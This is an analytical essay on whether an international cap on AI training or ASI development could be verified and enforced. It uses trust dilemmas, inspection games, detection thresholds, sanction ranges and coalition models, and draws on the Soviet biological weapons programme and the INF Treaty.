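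Advocates of an American race to ASI argue that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the United States has to get there first. Katzke and Futerman accept the premise about military advantage for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes racing irrational.

If ASI were so powerful, a rival that saw it coming would consider the project a threat to its existence. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against the data centres or chip factories before the work was finished, risking a wider war. A system able to defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous to its owners if they lost control of it. One state could pull so far ahead only if progress were very fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even an obedient ASI would give the few people in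 charge of it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint (C), 2 for racing alone (T), 1 for mutual racing (R) and 0 for restraint alone (S). Their printed table matches this description only if the column player's payoff is read first. A state that trusts its rival to comply expects 10 from complying and 2 from cheating. They infer that verification could be "far from perfect" and that a treaty would be unlikely to need enforcement.

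How far from perfect depends on the payoffs. Let q be the probability that a state gives to its rival's compliance. The state does at least as well by complying when qC + (1 − q)S is no smaller than qT + (1 − q)R, which means that q must be at least (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)]. With the payoffs above, this comes to 1/9, or about 11%. The next table changes only T:

| Payoff from racing alone (T) | C − T | Confidence needed in the rival's compliance |
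|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 11% |
| 6 | 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 1 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 11 | −1 | No level is enough |

The confidence a state needs depends on how much better mutual restraint is than cheating successfully, and on what the state loses by being the only one to comply. Katzke and Futerman say that states need less confidence when mutual restraint is much better than mutual racing, but the confidence needed rises from 11% to 91% across the table even though C is 10 and R is 1 in every row. Showing that a race would be terrible for everybody isn't enough to justify assuming compliance, since that is equally true in a severe prisoner's dilemma.

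The danger of war also reduces T less than it seems to, because a rival attacks a project only if it knows about it. Katzke and Futerman list successful concealment as one of the conditions under which a state could build ASI without a serious risk of war, but they argue that a project of that size would be nearly impossible to hide. They may be right, but then their argument also relies on violations being visible. A state that cheated secretly would have only the other two dangers to fear, and leaders who expected to control the ASI themselves might not see a concentration of power as a danger.

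### Governments that doubt the danger

A government can accept that ASI is dangerous and still build it. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is 90% confident that it could control an ASI and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. They assume that the United States would regard Chinese military dominance as no better than losing control. Building then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk, so the United States builds.

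This is still a trust dilemma, because if the United States were sure that China would hold back, it would be choosing between a 10% risk and none, and would hold back too. But if the United States were 99% sure of controlling its own system, it would hold back only if it thought the chance of a Chinese ASI was below 1%. A government that feared a 50% chance of losing control could tolerate much more doubt about its rival. The governments least worried about AI therefore need the most reassurance, which is a problem for a defence that was supposed to reduce the need for verification.

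In that example, the United States gains nothing from victory except safety from China. Katzke and Futerman adopt defensive realism, a theory in which states act mainly to protect their own survival and don't seek dominance. If a government also values dominance, T can exceed C. Let the present situation be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a lead under the government's control W. Suppose an attempt at victory ends in either that lead or a catastrophe. A government that sees a 10% risk of catastrophe prefers the attempt to mutual restraint if W is above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. At a 50% risk, W would have to be above 2, while at a 1% risk, a lead only slightly better than the present situation would be enough.

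Some influential Americans seem to want more than safety. Katzke and Futerman quote a congressional advisory commission that recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who called that year for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Neither speaks for the US government, but an argument that treats states as purely defensive leaves out a motive that people in Washington openly express.

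The argument is also weaker for a training cap than for a ban on ASI, because a state can break a cap without building anything like ASI. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a modest improvement gives no decisive advantage and that rivals can keep up with gradual progress. Both the benefit of cheating and the added risk of losing control would then be small, so T could still exceed C. A series of such violations could also leave a state much closer to ASI than its rival realised.

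Anyone who relies on C being above T would have to show that both governments rank them that way for the particular violations the treaty forbids, and will do so for as long as the treaty lasts. That is hard to show for an agreement that might run for decades, during which the United States would have several presidents. Each government would also need some evidence of the other's ranking. Speeches about the dangers of AI are weak evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same speeches. It would be stronger evidence if a government restrained its own companies before any treaty obliged it to, or let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

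Anyone who thinks that T is above C would have to show that a government expects to control a stronger system, hide it for long enough and gain something its rival couldn't soon match. Secretly building isolated computing centres would be a sign of this. Refusing inspections would be a less reliable sign, because a state whose training runs comply might still refuse in order to protect military and commercial secrets. A modeller who doesn't know which ranking is correct should work out the results for both, because wrongly assuming that nobody wants to cheat could leave one side unprotected.

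### How often do states keep their word?

If states usually kept their promises, a modeller could assume compliance without further defence. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) takes roughly this view, which George Downs and his co-authors call the "managerial" school. This school holds that states generally comply with treaties even though other states rarely punish violations. When a state does fall short, it is usually because the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or skill to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed. The school therefore recommends clarifying the rules, helping the state and making everyone's conduct more transparent. It argues against punishment because punishment is expensive and can set off a cycle of retaliation.

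Some scholars suspect that coercion could even do harm. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan note that some studies of private contracts suggest the threat of legal sanctions can crowd out voluntary cooperation. They explore whether too much third-party enforcement could reduce the value of treaties in the same way, but acknowledge that governments and individuals make decisions differently.

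In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally good but deny that this proves much. They imagine a school-board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect members to break.

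Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In one of their calculations, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and can agree to cut them. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop both countries from cheating on a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The model explains why shallow treaties could have excellent compliance records with hardly any enforcement, and why deeper treaties might not.

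The UN climate convention is an extreme example of a shallow treaty. In 2008, Barrett described compliance with it as perfect and membership as nearly complete, but it didn't require anyone to reduce emissions. He took a similar view of the 2015 Paris Agreement. According to State of the Planet's *Don’t Be Bewitched by Paris Climate Change Deal*, he said governments could agree on it because its targets were voluntary and it had no way to enforce them.

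Political scientists have also tried to measure whether treaties change behaviour. In 2000, Beth Simmons studied an International Monetary Fund obligation not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. She found that governments that had formally accepted the obligation were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the governments that accepted it were mostly those already able and willing to comply, and that the apparent effect shrank greatly once she allowed for this. Simmons and a co-author then compared governments that had accepted the obligation with similar ones that hadn't, and still found an effect. Estimates of how much compliance the treaty caused therefore depend on which governments researchers compare.

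A training cap would be a deep treaty by the standard of Downs and colleagues. The limit in the MIRI draft is below the compute that leading developers have already used to train single models, and without a treaty they would use much more. Good compliance with shallow agreements therefore gives little reason to expect good compliance with a cap. If both governments signed a strict cap, that would at least show that they wanted something from it, but either might mainly want to slow the other down.

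Another weakness of compliance records is that they include only discovered violations, so a successful secret violation looks like compliance. This may matter little for environmental and trade treaties, since pollution and tariffs tend to be noticed eventually, but it matters more for arms control. Even the managerial school relies on discovery. Chayes and Chayes argue that a "high probability of discovery" would deter a state considering a deliberate violation, whether or not sanctions followed. Their argument supports transparency, but it gives no reason to expect compliance where transparency is missing.

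### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Members of the convention can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments received a detailed account of the programme only in 1989, when a senior scientist defected, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

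The case shows that a major power can sign a total ban and break it on a large scale for many years. Concern for its reputation didn't stop the Soviet Union, and suspicion without proof didn't lead to a response that ended the programme. Until the defection, a study that counted only proven violations would have classed the Soviet Union as compliant.

The motive is less clear. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the civilian organisation, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the United States had given up its biological weapons. If their superiors thought the same, the Soviet Union may have cheated because it distrusted its rival, as a state would in a trust dilemma. It may equally have wanted an advantage that nobody else had. Either motive would have led to the same secret programme, so outsiders could not have inferred the motive from the programme alone.

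A training run is harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) contrasts a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, with a missile silo, which is large, fixed and has an obvious purpose. It places frontier computing between the two. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is an industrial installation that uses a lot of power and depends on a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products or military programmes, and its appearance doesn't reveal which. A government should therefore find it easier to detect a large secret data centre than to determine what a declared one is computing.

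The Soviet programme also never gave Moscow a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent, so the other members could still respond after years of cheating. If a few months of secret AI training could produce a lasting lead, taking as long to discover the cheating would be much more dangerous.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the standard example of a deep agreement that rivals carried out. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two thirds of them Soviet. Each country's inspectors checked the other's work, so neither government had to rely on the other's reputation or on a theory about its preferences.

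Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty and New START, had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Under weaker systems, international inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. A training cap that monitored only registered clusters would have the same gap. Even the strongest systems may have missed violations, because a violation that nobody found wouldn't be in the record.

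The later dispute over the INF Treaty shows that detection may not resolve a dispute or restore compliance. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, in flight tests that American officials said had begun in 2008. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations of its own. The United States restricted exports to two Russian companies in December 2017 for helping to produce the missile, and left the treaty in 2019, but Russia kept the missile.

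The treaty is also weaker evidence about a training cap than the number of destroyed missiles suggests. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, including missiles on submarines and aircraft that could reach many of the same targets, so neither could have gained a decisive advantage by hiding a few of the banned ones. In the two-state example, this corresponds to a small extra payoff from cheating. Daley points out that some arms agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI might offer no such basis. The objection of Downs and colleagues also applies, because by 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race, and the treaty may partly have recorded a change of policy already under way.

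It is also harder to verify the destruction of a trained AI model than of a missile. A government can cut up a missile in front of inspectors, and building another takes time and a factory. A model is a computer file that people can copy, so inspectors who arrived after a forbidden run couldn't be sure they had deleted every copy. Daley remarks that a system supplies "information, not a warning" if it discovers a run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

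The INF Treaty's on-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, because the missiles they covered were gone. The disputed Russian tests began about seven years later, and the United States had to detect them with its own intelligence services. Inspectors verifying a training cap could never finish their work, because the chips that make a forbidden run possible would stay in use for permitted purposes.

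## How likely must detection be to make cheating unprofitable?

No inspection system catches every violation. A treaty can still work, but detection must be likely enough that a state expects to lose by cheating. In a model that assumes compliance, both states get the full value of mutual restraint whether the chance of detection is 0% or 100%, so monitoring looks like a waste of money.

### The break-even point

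Suppose state A is considering a secret training run while state B complies. Let p be the chance that B discovers the run in time for a response to matter. If B discovers it, B resumes its own programme and A gets the payoff from mutual racing (R). If B doesn't, A gets the payoff from racing alone (T). On average, cheating gives A

pR + (1 − p)T.

Complying gives A the payoff from mutual restraint (C). It is at least as good as cheating if C ≥ pR + (1 − p)T, which rearranges to

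p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

In Gan's illustration, T is 3.2, C is 2.5 and R is 1.0, so the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At that level a cheater has a 32% chance of getting 1.0 and a 68% chance of getting 3.2. The average is 2.5, the same as it would get by complying.

The threshold is low because a cheater in this example risks losing 1.5 in order to gain 0.7. Other payoffs give very different answers:

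| Payoffs | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| Gan's values (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0) | 32% |
| Racing alone is worth more (T = 5) | 63% |
| Racing alone is worth far more (T = 32) | 95% |
| A race is less damaging (R = 2) | 58% |
| A race is more damaging (R = 0) | 22% |
| The treaty is worth less (C = 1.5) | 77% |

The size of T made no difference when cheating was certain to succeed, but now it moves the threshold from 32% to 95%. Gan's values are only illustrative, so treaty designers can't use 32% as a target. The formula is more useful for showing what they would have to find out, most importantly how much each government thinks a secret lead would be worth.

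The United States and China would probably have different thresholds, and a common inspection standard would have to meet the higher one. The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, has had a similar problem. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, report that its administrators tried to rely on detection probabilities alone, although states' incentives differed. The American statistician Carl Bennett objected that they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem".

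The calculation also assumes that A is sure of B's compliance. If A suspects B of cheating, complying is riskier, because A might be the only one doing so. With Gan's values, and the same detection probability for both states, the threshold rises to about 42% if A thinks there is an even chance that B is cheating. It rises further if B may not respond to what it discovers, reaching 64% if the chance of a response is only even. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violator.

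A state can also choose how to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the detection probability of a whole verification system is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational violator takes the route with the lowest risk of discovery. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a forbidden run in a declared data centre but only a 20% chance of finding one at a secret site. The relevant probability is 20%. With Gan's values, cheating at the secret site has an average payoff of 2.76, more than the 2.5 from complying. Averaging the two probabilities would give 55% and wrongly make cheating look unprofitable. The rule is approximate because hiding a run may be much more expensive on one route than another, and a state could also spread small violations over several routes.

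### Deterring a state and preventing harm

At the threshold, a state that cheats still escapes detection about 68% of the time. Gan's condition applies to a rational state that knows the odds of detection, and some states won't be like that. A government that believed the detection probability was 25% when it was really 50% would expect a payoff of 2.65 from cheating, so it would cheat. A company might start a run without telling its government, or a new leader might value victory more than the leader who signed the treaty.

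A treaty that has to guard against such cases needs much better monitoring. If B wants an attempt to succeed no more than 10% of the time, it needs a detection probability of 90%. In Gan's model, that takes about six times as much monitoring as the break-even level.

If A cheats and the detection probability is 32%, B has a 32% chance of getting 1.0 by restarting and a 68% chance of getting 0.6 by holding back alone. On average B would get about 0.73, less than the 1.0 it would get in an open race without a treaty.

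Discovery may not make the world safer either. Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both states pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. So when B discovers A's secret run and restarts its own programme, the risk doubles. Under these assumptions, detection reduces the risk only by deterring cheating. Once A has started a secret run, detection improves B's strategic position but makes catastrophe more likely. A response that shut down A's run would be much more valuable.

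### False alarms

Gan's game leaves out false alarms, but real inspectors can raise false alarms as well as miss violations. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, which involves a trade-off between these two errors. For example, if inspectors treated every unexplained rise in a data centre's power use as a forbidden training run, they would catch more violations but also accuse more innocent operators.

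False alarms weaken deterrence because they make complying less rewarding. Suppose a state that complies has a 10% chance of facing a false accusation that sets off a race. Its average payoff from complying then falls from 2.5 to 2.35, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 32% to 39%.

Two rival governments can't easily choose how damaging a race would be, but an agreement that punishes AI developers with fines or the loss of a licence can choose the size of the sanction. Consider a developer that can join the agreement and comply, join and secretly cheat, or stay outside and get 0. The figures are purely illustrative and share one scale, such as billions of euros:

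| | Value |
|---|---|
| Benefit of membership | 0.48 |
| Cost of following the rules | 0.20 |
| Extra gain from cheating | 0.35 |
| Cost of hiding a violation | 0.10 |
| Chance of a sanction when cheating | 50% |
| Chance of a sanction when complying | 6% |

Let F be the loss from a sanction. A developer that joins and complies gets 0.48 − 0.20 − 0.06F, which is 0.28 − 0.06F. One that joins and cheats gets 0.48 + 0.35 − 0.10 − 0.5F, which is 0.73 − 0.5F. Complying is better than cheating if F is above 0.45/0.44, or about 1.02, and better than staying outside if F is below 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67. Between those two values, a developer will join and comply.

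The range depends on how well inspectors can tell cheats from honest members:

| | Smallest sanction that deters cheating | Largest sanction that honest developers accept |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Detection halves to 25% | 2.37 | 4.67 |
| False sanctions double to 12% | 1.18 | 2.33 |
| Both changes | 3.46 | 2.33 |

In the last row, no sanction works, because any sanction large enough to deter cheating would drive honest developers away. Even with the original rate of false sanctions, no sanction works if the detection probability falls below about 16%.

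Halving the probability of detection can make a developer cheat without reducing membership. Suppose the sanction is 2. With the original figures, a developer gets 0.16 by complying and −0.27 by cheating, so it complies. When detection halves, cheating gives it 0.23, so it joins and cheats. Under a model that assumes compliance, this would still count as a success because the developer is a member. The best sanction under that model would be zero, since a sanction could fall only on innocent developers and would make membership less attractive. Once cheating is possible, the sanction has to be at least 1.02 with the original figures.

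False alarms also make up a growing share of all findings as compliance improves. If 10% of developers cheat, then with the original rates about 5% of all developers receive a deserved sanction and 5.4% an undeserved one. If only 1% cheat, more than nine in ten sanctions fall on honest developers. When compliance is high, other treaty members would therefore have good reason to doubt any single finding, and a real cheater could exploit that doubt. To make a finding convincing, inspectors would need a way to follow up an alarm with a more reliable check before anyone imposed a penalty.

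### Inspectors choose too

So far the detection probability has been fixed. In practice, someone decides how often to inspect, based partly on how likely cheating seems. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation it may have an interest in violating.

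Such models go back to the early nuclear negotiations. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector should use a limited number of inspections within a fixed period. One of his examples was a nuclear test ban under which inspectors could investigate only some of the earth tremors that might have been secret tests.

A small case, solved with the formulas in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), shows how hard it can be to make cheating unprofitable. An inspector has one inspection to use in two years. The state sees whether the inspector comes, and it can cheat once. It gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if it is caught. The inspector does best to come in the first year with a probability of one third. If the state cheats in the first year, it has a one-third chance of losing 1 and a two-thirds chance of gaining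 1, an average gain of one third. If it waits, there is a one-third chance that the inspector will already have come, so that it can cheat safely in the second year. Otherwise it expects the inspector and complies, gaining nothing, so its average gain is again one third. The inspector usually saves the inspection for the second year because the state can cheat safely once the inspection is over.

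Now suppose there is only one period, and the inspector and the state choose at the same moment. As in Gan's example, cheating gains the state 0.7 if it succeeds and costs the state 1.5 if the inspector discovers it. An inspection costs 0.1 and always finds a violation, while a missed violation costs the inspector 1. In the table, the inspector's payoff comes first:

| | State complies | State cheats |
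|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −0.1, 0 | −0.1, −1.5 |
| **Inspector doesn't inspect** | 0, 0 | −1, 0.7 |

No cell is stable. If the state always complied, the inspector would gain 0.1 by not inspecting, and then the state would cheat. If the state always cheated, the inspector would always inspect, and then the state would comply. In the only equilibrium, neither can predict what the other will do. The inspector inspects 32% of the time, the rate at which the state is indifferent between cheating and complying. The state cheats 10% of the time, the rate at which the inspector's expected loss from not inspecting (10% of 1) equals the 0.1 it loses by inspecting.

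An inspector who believed that the state would comply would have no reason to inspect, and without inspections the state would cheat. The result doesn't require a government to choose at random whether to cheat, because the 10% can also describe the inspector's uncertainty when it doesn't know the state's exact payoffs.

### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce cheating

The obvious remedy is to punish violations more severely. In this game, that changes how often the inspector inspects and leaves the rate of cheating alone:

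| State's loss from detected cheating | Inspection rate | Cheating rate | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 10% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 19% | 10% | 8.1% |
| 15 | 4% | 10% | 9.6% |

A heavier penalty discourages the state from cheating at first. The inspector then sees fewer violations and inspects less, until cheating is as common as before. More of it now goes undetected because inspections are less frequent.

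Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather. The chance of rain is the same whether or not people go out, but police who see drivers obeying the speed limit have less reason to patrol. Tsebelis shows that the same logic applies to rewards for good behaviour, so if a treaty offered complying states more technology or trade, the model predicts fewer inspections and no less cheating.

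Laboratory experiments support only part of this. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which uses inspection games to study the oversight of AI systems, reports that people in the inspector's role inspect less when penalties rise, but that potential offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) uses tax evasion to argue that Tsebelis's result is misleading, because this kind of equilibrium doesn't settle how rational players would act. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) challenges the result with evolutionary game theory, which follows how behaviour spreads through a population. That approach suits motorists or taxpayers better than two governments, which have few chances to learn by trial and error. Penalties may still deter cheating, but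 the experiments give treaty designers a reason to worry that inspectors will relax when penalties are severe.

The cheating rate in the model depends on the inspector's costs and benefits. If an inspection cost 0.05 instead of 0.1, cheating would fall from 10% to 5%. If each inspection found only half of all violations, cheating would double to 20%, because inspections would be less worthwhile.

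The rate also depends on what the inspector gains from finding a violation. The example assumes that discovery prevents all the harm, but von Stengel notes that inspection games usually treat a discovered violation as worse for the inspector than compliance, an idea Michael Maschler first proposed in the 1960s. Two rivals that inspect each other are an extreme case. With Gan's values, B loses 1.9 if it misses A's cheating and still loses 1.5 if it finds it, because the discovery leads to a race. Finding the cheating saves B only 0.4, so A would have to cheat 25% of the time before B would give up 0.1 to inspect.

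### Announcing the inspection rate

Some cheating persists in the simultaneous game because the inspector can't promise to keep inspecting a state that complies. In Maschler's 1966 version, which von Stengel generalises, the inspector can make that promise. It announces a probability of inspection and lets a random device, such as a roulette wheel, decide each time. The state knows the probability but not whether it will be inspected next time.

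With the figures above, the inspector announces a rate of just over 32%. The state would now lose on average by cheating, so it complies every time. The inspector inspects about as often as before, but its average loss falls from 0.10 to 0.03 because it no longer misses any violations. For a rival government with Gan's payoffs, the loss would fall from nearly 0.48 to 0.03. The state is no worse off, because in the simultaneous game it did no better by cheating than by complying.

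An announced rate also makes heavier penalties useful. If the state's loss from detected cheating doubles to 3, the inspector can announce a rate of 19% instead of 32% and still secure full compliance. This lowers inspection costs without increasing cheating, because the inspector has committed not to reduce the rate further.

A model that assumes compliance would correctly predict the state's behaviour in this case, but it would omit the reason the state complies, which is that inspections make cheating unprofitable. If a government relied on the model and cut the inspections, the state would soon stop complying.

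The method is sensitive to mistakes about the state's payoffs. Suppose the inspector announces 33%, but successful cheating is worth 1.0 to the state, not the assumed 0.7. The true threshold is then 40%, so the state cheats every time. Announcing 50% would allow for such errors and cost only 0.05 on average in this example, but inspections of military or commercial data centres could be much more expensive.

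Making the announced rate credible is harder, because the inspector would still like to skip an inspection and save the money, and a state that expected this would cheat. A treaty can remove the temptation by fixing the number of inspections and their budget in advance. Avenhaus and Krieger describe the IAEA as working in roughly this way. The agency's stated aim is to deter states "by the risk of early detection", and it doesn't decide each year whether deterrence is worth the cost.

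Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a case based on European stores of spent nuclear fuel. Inspectors check everything at the end of the year and can make one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. A violator's gain grows with the time before discovery. The inspectors' best strategy is to choose the three dates with probabilities of one third, one half and one sixth, respectively. The expected time to discovery is then at most 1.83 quarters, whenever the violation begins. A sanction worth more than 1.83 quarters of illegal gains is therefore enough to secure compliance, whereas without the surprise visit it would have to exceed four quarters of gains. The inspectors don't need to know the size of the gain or the sanction to set these probabilities, which is a great advantage because both are often impossible to estimate well.

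If the number of inspections is fixed and the state can count them, the state in von Stengel's model complies while any remain and cheats once they run out. A training cap would therefore need enough inspections to last as long as the cap.

Another option is to assign inspections to a separate organisation with its own reasons to carry them out. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes that a separately rewarded supervisor can make an inspection policy credible again, though it may collude with the party it monitors. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified*, likewise includes credibility in its definition of an announced strategy.

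The MIRI draft would have difficulty making an announced inspection rate credible for suspicious sites, because a government could veto inspections of itself. The United States and China could solve this by agreeing on a random inspection schedule when they sign the treaty, with inspections going ahead unless both countries vote to stop them.

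## Does the cost of verification change who joins?

The members of a treaty between sovereign states have to pay for its inspections. In the standard coalition model, this cost makes fewer treaties worth having, but those that do form can have more members than they would if checking compliance were free.

### Members who pay for a monitor

McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, add an independent monitor to the coalition model. They had in mind the Kyoto Protocol's Compliance Committee, which could lower a country's emission limit for the next period as punishment for exceeding the current one. Barrett argued that a treaty that can deter exit needs nothing more to secure compliance, but this doesn't apply in their model because members can't see whether the others are restraining their pollution. Each member pays a fee to the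 monitor, which audits members at random and fines any it catches cheating.

Let c be the cost of restraint to a state, and b the benefit that its restraint gives to every state, including itself. A member that cheats saves c and loses b, so it gains c − b. If each member pays a fee x, its chance of facing an audit is αx, where α is the number of audits that one unit of money buys. The fine is f. To deter cheating, the expected fine αxf must be at least c − b. Members pay no more than they have to, so

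x = (c − b) / (αf).

Each member of a coalition of size s gets bs − c − x. The stable coalition is the smallest one whose members don't lose by it, so it needs at least (c + x)/b members. If compliance were free (x = 0), it would need only c/b.

In the earlier example with ten states, c is 1 and b is 0.3, so a cheat gains 0.7. Suppose the fine is 1.4 and each audit costs 0.6. The monitor must then audit half the members, which costs 0.3 per member. A coalition of four, which was stable when compliance was free, would now lose 0.1 per member. With five members, each gets 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2, so the stable coalition grows from four to five. Total welfare rises from 8 to 8.5, because the fifth member's restraint adds 2 and monitoring costs 1.5.

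When compliance was free, five members couldn't stay together because any of them could leave and get 1.2 while the other four carried on. Once monitoring costs each member 0.3, the remaining four would do better to end the treaty. Each member therefore stays, because leaving would end the treaty and give it 0. The audits themselves don't cause this, since any other unavoidable charge of 0.3 per member would enlarge the coalition in the same way, even if every member were perfectly honest.

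The following table shows what happens at other costs:

| Monitoring cost per member | Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 1.9 | 10 | 0.1 | – | 1 |
| Above 2 | None | – | 0 | 0 |

If monitoring costs each member more than 2, no agreement forms, because each state would gain only 2 before that cost even if all ten joined. A model that assumed free compliance would still predict four members and a total welfare of 8.

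McEvoy and Stranlund derive a general condition by treating the number of members as continuous. Costly monitoring raises total welfare if the number of states is greater than (2c + x)/b. This threshold is about 7.7 when monitoring costs 0.3, so ten states are enough, but they are too few if it costs 1 or more. Real treaties have whole numbers of members, so a cost too small to require another member only lowers total welfare, as in the second row.

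The members gain nothing from the larger treaty. When the cost rises from 0 to 0.3, the four original members still get 0.2 each and the fifth member's payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.2, while the payoff of each of the five remaining outsiders rises from 1.2 to 1.5. McEvoy and Stranlund warn that countries that strongly dislike inequality might refuse to form a treaty that benefits outsiders so much. They also point out that a treaty is harder to coordinate when it needs more members.

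Inaccurate audits strengthen both effects. Suppose audits wrongly flag 20% of compliant members and miss 30% of cheats. The difference in expected fines between cheating and complying is then half as large as with perfect audits, so the monitor has to audit every member instead of half of them. The cost doubles to 0.6 and the treaty needs six members. If the two error rates total 100% or more, no agreement can form, because an audit is no more likely to flag a cheat than a compliant member.

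McEvoy and Stranlund's formula for this case leaves out fines mistakenly imposed on honest members. In the example, these fines would average 0.28 per member, and each member of a coalition of six would have a net loss of 0.08. The treaty would need a seventh member unless it returned the money.

A model with free compliance gives an upper limit on the range of problems for which a treaty is worthwhile, because monitoring costs always shrink that range. It doesn't always give an upper limit on what the treaty achieves, since monitoring costs can sometimes increase that, as the rise from 8 to 8.5 shows.

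### Two states and three

A treaty between the only two states that matter can't grow, because both are already members. In the earlier two-state example, restraint costs 1 and gives each state 0.6, so each gains 0.2 if both comply. A monitoring fee of 0.1 halves that gain, and a fee above 0.2 ends the agreement. The welfare condition can't hold for two states, because it would require b to be greater than c, and then each state would restrain itself without a treaty. So for a cap that depended only on the United States and China, a model with free compliance does give an upper limit on the gains, and any spending on verification reduces them.

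The effect could return with a third state. Suppose three states have the same costs and benefits as the two above. If compliance is free, two of them form a treaty and total welfare is 1.6. If monitoring costs 0.25 per member, two members would each lose 0.05, so all three have to join and total welfare rises to 1.65. But this assumes the third state understands that the treaty will fail without it, and that the other two would let it fail.

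### Compliance in the laboratory

*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) tested the prediction on 160 students, who played for money in groups of ten. In each of 13 rounds, students decided whether to join an agreement to produce a unit of a good that benefited everyone in the group but cost the student producing it more than they got back. They could see how many others had joined so far. The agreement took effect only if enough students joined, and the researchers reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

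In the simplest version, members produced their unit automatically and the agreement needed three members. In another version, members paid for monitoring and could break their promise. Cheating gained them 4, but an 80% chance of an audit and a fine of 6 made the expected fine 4.8. With the monitoring cost included, the agreement in theory needed six members. A third version also needed six members and cost the same to join, but nobody could cheat. In the last version, members could cheat and all ten students had to join.

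| Members needed | Cheating possible | Agreement formed | Members who complied | Average units produced | Units predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 96% | – | 4.10 | 3 |
| 6 | No | 62% | – | 3.81 | 6 |
| 6 | Yes | 54% | 68% | 2.46 | 6 |
| 10 | Yes | 89% | 71% | 6.31 | 10 |

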